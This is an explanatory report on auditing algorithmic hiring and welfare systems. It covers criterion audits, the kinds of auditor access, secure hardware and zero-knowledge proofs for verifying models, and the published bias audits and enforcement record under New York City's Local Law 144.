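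Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, accept paid auditors if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the client other services and legal liability for false assurance. They also want to limit the auditor's discretion through a "criterion audit", which compares the system with a public list of conditions. Each condition has to be specific enough for the evidence to show clearly whether the system meets it. The audit has five steps:

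1. The auditor learns how the system works and which rules apply.
2. The organisation submits evidence for each criterion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a verdict on each criterion and an overall opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

A worked example for auditing hiring tools under New York City's law has 14 criteria. Eight concern the calculation of disparate impact, three concern who in the organisation is responsible for bias, and three concern the organisation's risk assessment. Findings in one part can affect the checks in another. For example, if the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio accounts for page position.

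In this version the organisation runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run their own tests may not be independent enough to judge them. That concern is fair, but this approach lets the organisation choose the data, so an auditor could certify a correct calculation based on a sample that suits the organisation. The method is also quicker for audit firms, and all six researchers list an affiliation with one, BABL AI.

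An assessment is only as strict as its criteria. The welfare office could meet a requirement to "have tested the system for bias" with very weak evidence, but on the figures above it would fail a requirement that the gap be at most 6 points, with the burden of proof on the office.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor also needs access that suits the claim. The table adapts Cen and Alur's comparison and adds records of use, which matter for an impact assessment:

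| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: the auditor submits cases and sees the outputs | How the system treats those cases, including ones that haven't occurred yet | Why it does so, and what the developer intended |
| The model's internals | Which inputs and calculations produce an output | What happens to people afterwards |
| Records of development | Which groups the data omit, and what the developer told the system to optimise | How the finished model behaves |
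| Records of use | Who was flagged, what staff decided and who appealed | How the system would treat people who haven't applied |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Two models trained on the same data can behave differently, so an auditor can't tell from the data alone how a particular model treats people. Queries also reveal less about trade secrets than the other kinds of access, and an auditor can reuse the same test after the developer changes the model.

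Development records can reveal problems that are easy to miss when querying the system. Around 2017, one part of Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who read the algorithm's objective could have questioned that weight at the start, whereas someone submitting test posts would have had to guess what to look for.

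Cen and Alur consider query results faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This holds only if the auditor is querying the system in use, and an audited organisation can present a better model instead. The auditor can make this substitution harder by rescoring a random sample of past applications from the organisation's logs with the model provided and comparing the results with the scores recorded at the time.

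### Queries run by the data holder

Many organisations refuse access to protect trade secrets or people's privacy. The simplest way around this is for the organisation to run the auditor's calculations itself:

1. The office gives the auditor a description of its data and a few made-up records.
2. The auditor writes a program and tests it on those records.
3. The office runs the program on the real data.
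4. The office removes totals for very small groups and returns the rest.

Amsterdam's staff ran tests for journalists in much this way. It costs some staff time and works for a model of any size.

Totals can still expose individuals. If an auditor asks how many people in a district were flagged, then asks again but excludes one household, the difference reveals how many people in that household were flagged. The office therefore has to check each new request against earlier ones. The larger weakness is that the auditor has to trust the office to run the program unchanged and on all the records.

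### Secure hardware that signs the result

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the owner of the computer can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
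2. The sealed area starts from publicly known software, and the hardware signs a statement identifying that software.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The program runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model, program and data, and a public log stores it.

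The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the model. If the model later runs on the same kind of hardware, its users can also get a signed statement that an answer came from the audited version.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Running the model in the sealed area cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same kind of processor outside. They also report that an ordinary processor cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but that comparison doesn't include the sealed area. Their price table lists the full method at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), about 48 times the $0.12 for a graphics processor. They expect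 newer hardware to reduce this to about five times.

Fitting the model into the available memory also required compressing it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the original. The signed result is therefore good evidence about the compressed model, but weaker evidence about the original. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and a flaw in the hardware could leak both the model and the test. Cost and memory should not be much of an obstacle for the welfare office, whose scoring model is probably small.

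### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a hardware maker. It lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) explains the method's two parts. The first is a commitment, a short code computed from the model that reveals nothing about it. The developer can't later claim that the code belongs to a different model. The second is the proof itself. If the statement is false, the developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes the check.

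South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply this to ordinary test results. For the welfare system, their approach would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model.
2. The developer and the regulator agree on the test data and the metric.
3. The developer runs the model on the data and generates a proof that the committed model produced these outputs, and that they give the stated result.
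4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

FairProof issues a certificate for each person. The certificate proves that the model's decision would stay the same whatever the person's race or sex, as long as their other details changed by less than a stated amount. On a standard set of German credit data, certificates averaged 43.5 kilobytes and took an average of 1.17 minutes each to generate, so 1,000 applicants would take about 20 hours.

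However, such a certificate can't rule out bias between groups. The Latin American child-welfare model didn't use Indigenous status, so changing that status wouldn't have changed any child's score. Each child could have received a certificate, even though Indigenous children had higher scores on average.

The main obstacle has been computing time. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier method would need about 343,000 seconds, or four days, to prove the fairness of a network with 62,000 parameters, while its own method took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million. The new method saves time by using the model's parameters and the average and range of each input in each group to calculate a limit on the gap between the groups' selection rates, without running the model on individual records.

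This limit applies to any set of people who match those averages and ranges, so it is more general than a result on one dataset. But it may be well above the actual gap, so a fair model could look unfair. It also depends on accurate averages. If the developer takes them from a national census and the office's applicants are poorer than the general population, the limit may not hold for them.

The newest example, *ZK-SR117* (2026), proves the difference in selection rates between groups for a model tested on US mortgage applications from 2022. It divides 32,768 records into 32 batches and proves each in under four seconds, so the proofs take about two minutes in total. The proven difference was within 0.3 percentage points of the true value on the held-out test data. The paper covers only one kind of model and one task.

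Proving the answers of large language models is still mostly impractical. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving the answers to a 1,000-question test would take more than ten days. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) therefore prefers secure hardware for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

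| Method | Size of model | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Queries run by the data holder | Any | Staff time |
| Schnabl and colleagues, secure hardware | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| FairProof | About 130 parameters | 1.17 minutes per person |
| FairZK | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds per model |
| Language model proof cited by Zhang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 15 minutes per answer |

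Proofs can also cover how a developer built the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to both the training data and the model, and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request further calculations on both, which could confirm, for example, how many older people were in the training data.

### What a valid proof leaves out

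A proof can confirm that a calculation was done correctly even when the data is bad. *ZK-SR117* reports that, during testing, a placeholder code in the mortgage data distorted the fairness figure. If a program reads 9999 as an income when it means "unknown", it will compute the wrong average, and a proof would confirm that average. The data-cleaning rules are public, so outsiders can check this step too.

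The test data may also not represent the people the system is used on. A proof based on the welfare office's old paper forms would be valid, but it would not reflect the extra false alarms that phone photos caused among older applicants.

One partial remedy is to stop the organisation from choosing the test cases. In ZK-SR117, the lender commits to its data, and a number generated for that audit then determines which records are tested. If the lender can't predict the number, it can't pick favourable records. It could still delete unfavourable ones before committing, so an auditor should compare the total with an independent count. For the welfare office, that could be the number of application receipts it sent.

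A proof also can't show that the system predicts the right thing or how caseworkers use its scores. A hospital could prove that its algorithm predicts health costs equally well for Black and white patients, even though cost is a poor measure of how much care they need. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes a way to build such proofs into software audits and treats them as evidence for an auditor to use in a wider assessment, which seems the right role for them.

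Cryptographic proofs are most useful when a company has a real secret to protect. In Barcelona, TalentClue could have used one to prove how often its search returned women and men without revealing how it ranks candidates. But a proof couldn't have recovered the search terms that the agency's analysts never recorded. A public office that owns its model and keeps good logs needs cryptography less, because it can let an auditor query the system and inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement.

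## What New York City's bias audit law has produced

New York City's Local Law 144 is the fullest public test so far of a requirement to publish bias metrics. Since 5 July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Researchers have collected more than 100 of these audits, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law. They have learned much more about how employers respond to the requirement than about whether the tools discriminate.

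### Which tools need an audit, and who decides

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in employment decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) treats a tool as covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

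Suppose two companies rent the same program for scoring résumés. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The other shows recruiters the score and tells them to give more weight to the applicant's experience. Only the first company needs an audit, although an applicant would get the same score from both. Each employer decides which description fits its practice, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Canada's directive is stricter because it covers a system that supports a decision at any stage.

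The job must also be in the city. DCWP told auditors that a fully remote job counts if the employer's only office is in New York, and that it depends on the facts if the employer also has offices elsewhere. The duty falls on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction.

### What employers must publish

For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor computes the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer posts these figures with the number of applicants whose group is unknown and the date it began using the tool. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that the employer must also tell applicants about the tool, including what it evaluates and what data it uses. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one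 unless another law requires it, for example for an applicant with a disability.

The law sets no passing score for audits. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, because the fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day are for breaking the rules on audits and notices. Discrimination law applies separately. When the city council passed the law by 38 votes to 4, Fortune (2021) reported criticism that the audits could become a "fig leaf" for vendors and that they left out age and disability.

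Auditors also have a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can leave out data from certain periods if the report discloses this.

### The median rule for scores

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, the auditor computes each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the impact ratio the tool would have if every employer accepted half of its applicants.

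Few employers accept half of their applicants, and the relative gap between groups' selection rates usually grows as the cutoff rises. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and women average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 45% of women and 55% of men score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, it selects 7.8% of the women and 12.2% of the men, a ratio of 0.64. The employer's selection would fail the four-fifths rule even though the published ratio, which is based on the median, would pass.

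Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can also miss a difference completely. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) consider two groups that both average 50 points, with standard deviations of 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio is 1. At a cutoff of 64, about 1% of the first group would pass, compared with 16% of the second. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which would also have missed this difference.

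Filippi and colleagues then examined 77,460 candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100, with 50 as the cutoff. The company had trained ten models, and checking each one for sex and ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the result under the four-fifths rule changed depending on whether the ratio was calculated with the median score or the company's real cutoff. In three of those four, the ratio passed with the median and failed with the real cutoff.

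They propose two replacements: the average impact ratio across all possible cutoffs, and the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both measures would show the differences above, but unless the auditor weights the cutoffs, both include many that no employer would use. It would be simpler to publish the ratio at the employer's own cutoff or, for a tool with many users, for the top 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of applicants. The criticism has some credibility because all four researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells audits under the law.

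### The search for audits, and null compliance

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as if they were looking for a job. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had drawn 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
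|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Some had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 audits came to 13 different reports.

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders find no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may:

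- use no such tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- send its notices by email or post
- have posted the documents where nobody can find them

The website of an employer in the fifth group, which is breaking the law, looks the same as that of an employer in the first, which is doing nothing wrong. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

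The last explanation is plausible. In searches that failed to find an audit, students clicked through an average of 19 pages. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. (The paper also gives 96% as the share above 0.8, which doesn't match these counts.) But employers with bad results have good reason to hide them, because one continuing violation of the law costs at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken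 down a report with ratios below 0.8.

Part of the fear was that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would use a published ratio against the employer. That risk has fallen since the federal government turned against disparate-impact claims. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the EEOC had begun to apply existing law to hiring technology while she was chair, and that the Trump administration is now attacking this protection. But applicants can still sue. If fear of the EEOC was the main reason employers withheld audits, more audits should now appear, and a new count of published audits could test this.

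### What 116 audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of audits so far. The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry survey, but the law may not cover much of that software.

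| What the researchers found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| No clear job or position | 62% |
| No named auditor | 3.4% |

The 53% isn't directly comparable with the 2.3% that Wright and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. A full audit has 23 ratios, including those for combined groups. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, half of all audits would contain at least one such ratio. The 53% therefore doesn't show that half of the tools discriminate, especially as some low ratios come from very small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate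 was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Ratios above 1 should be impossible, because the rule divides each group's rate by the highest one. Most of the ratios above 1 came from audits of HireVue's tools by DCI Consulting, whose way of combining data sometimes compared groups against one that did not have the highest rate. Readers could also misinterpret the ratios for HackerRank's plagiarism detector. It "selects" people it suspects of cheating, so a low selection rate is good for a group.

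#### Missing group data

Some audits lacked data on race or sex for more than half of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how low each ratio could be, using bounds like those in the earlier example with 30 applicants of unknown group. If all applicants of unknown group belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If each group made up the same share of these applicants as of the others, 28% could be below 0.8.

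The calculation shows that many of the published passes depend on applicants the auditor left out. Neither figure is an estimate of how many ratios are actually below 0.8, because both assume that the tool rejected every unknown applicant assigned to the group.

#### Pooled, repeated and invented data

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. This helps when one employer has few applicants, but the audit may contain little or none of that employer's own data, and readers usually can't tell how much. The same tool can treat groups equally at one company's cutoff score and very differently at another's.

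Pooling may also explain what Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates", results that appear in several audits with no reason given. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seem to share some underlying analyses. Anyone who treated these audits as independent would count the same evidence several times.

If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. The rules define test data only as data that don't come from real use of the tool. In one audit, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number function, so any gap between groups was due to chance and the audit provided no information about the tool. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

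#### What auditors and vendors claim

Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green, for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but didn't publish the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit that Lam and colleagues propose, gave a tool "passed" verdicts although group data was missing for most of its applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by the firm with a failing verdict, possibly because employers don't post failures.

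In interviews that both research teams cite, auditors complained that they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the loose rules would let dishonest firms pick favourable data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate the required tests. The calculations are easy to automate because they are mostly division, so the quality of an audit depends largely on who chose the data.

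### Ten recommendations

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws:

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. A central public collection of audits, and a standard web address on each employer's site | Researchers needed hundreds of hours to find 44 reports |
| 2. Keep old audits online | Employers overwrote last year's audit with the new one |
| 3. A standard format that computers can read, with the tool's version and dates | Readers couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between audits |
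| 4. More protected groups | Audits rarely cover age, disability or pregnancy |
| 5. More access for auditors | Auditors struggled to get data and rarely reported what access they had |
| 6. Selection rates for people of unknown group, and bounds on the ratios | Missing data can hide a low ratio |
| 7. An account of how auditors combined the data, and metrics at realistic cutoffs | Pooling and the median rule hide what an employer does |
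| 8. Published guidelines for an auditor's verdict | Auditors invent their own meaning of "passed" |
| 9. The names of those responsible, and how the employer acts on the results | An audit leads to no required action |
| 10. Active enforcement, and registration of an audit before the employer uses the tool | Employers have little reason to comply |

The first three would cost very little and would make the existing audits far more useful. Registration would identify employers that admit the law applies to them, but not those that have decided it doesn't. To address that gap, Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any such number would be arbitrary. A minimum would make bad results more damaging to employers, so employers would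 probably be more tempted to hide audits unless they also had to file them with the city.

### Enforcement since the state audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department mainly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting, which would gain from stricter enforcement.

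DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence and the choice of data. DCWP had taken the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had posted audits, so it was checking those that had most visibly tried to comply. It hadn't begun to look for employers that should have posted an audit but hadn't.

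The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. The main weakness therefore remains, because applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them can't complain about it. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to start its own investigations, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP has this power and rarely uses it.

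Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff and a new research division. The firm advises companies to list their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

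So far, the city has mostly built capacity and stated its intention to enforce the law. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it, and there still seems to be no publicly reported fine. The several pending bills and rules that WilmerHale describes are mostly about prices, subscriptions and chatbots. A New York City Council bill provides for a study of how automated tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees, but the study wouldn't change what private employers must publish.

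### What the public record is worth

The law's defenders can point out that no earlier law anywhere required employers to publish bias audits of commercial hiring tools. The audits use the same basic metric and mostly the same groups, and outsiders could find their flaws because the numbers were public. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in published audits, using lists that researchers had made. Outsiders could not have checked the Canadian benefits model this way, because its published form gives only one accuracy figure, which is ambiguous.

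The law may also have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using automated hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues think the law's best chance of improving the industry is to make employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. But using fewer tools won't necessarily reduce discrimination, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for them.

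The critics are right that an audit certifies very little. It confirms only that an auditor calculated the ratio between two groups' rates, possibly using data from other companies' applicants or invented ones, at a cutoff the employer may never use. The audits are also hard to compare because of duplicates, different benchmarks and missing version numbers. They don't show whether hiring tools in New York have become fairer since 2023, because the employers with the worst results are probably the least likely to publish.

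The record is still worth keeping, mainly because better rules could make it much more informative with little extra work. The city could first require employers to file a short declaration for every scoring tool they consider outside the law, explaining why. An inspector could then watch recruiters use the tool and check whether the stated reason is true. Outsiders could also tell an employer that has no tool from one that claims an exemption.
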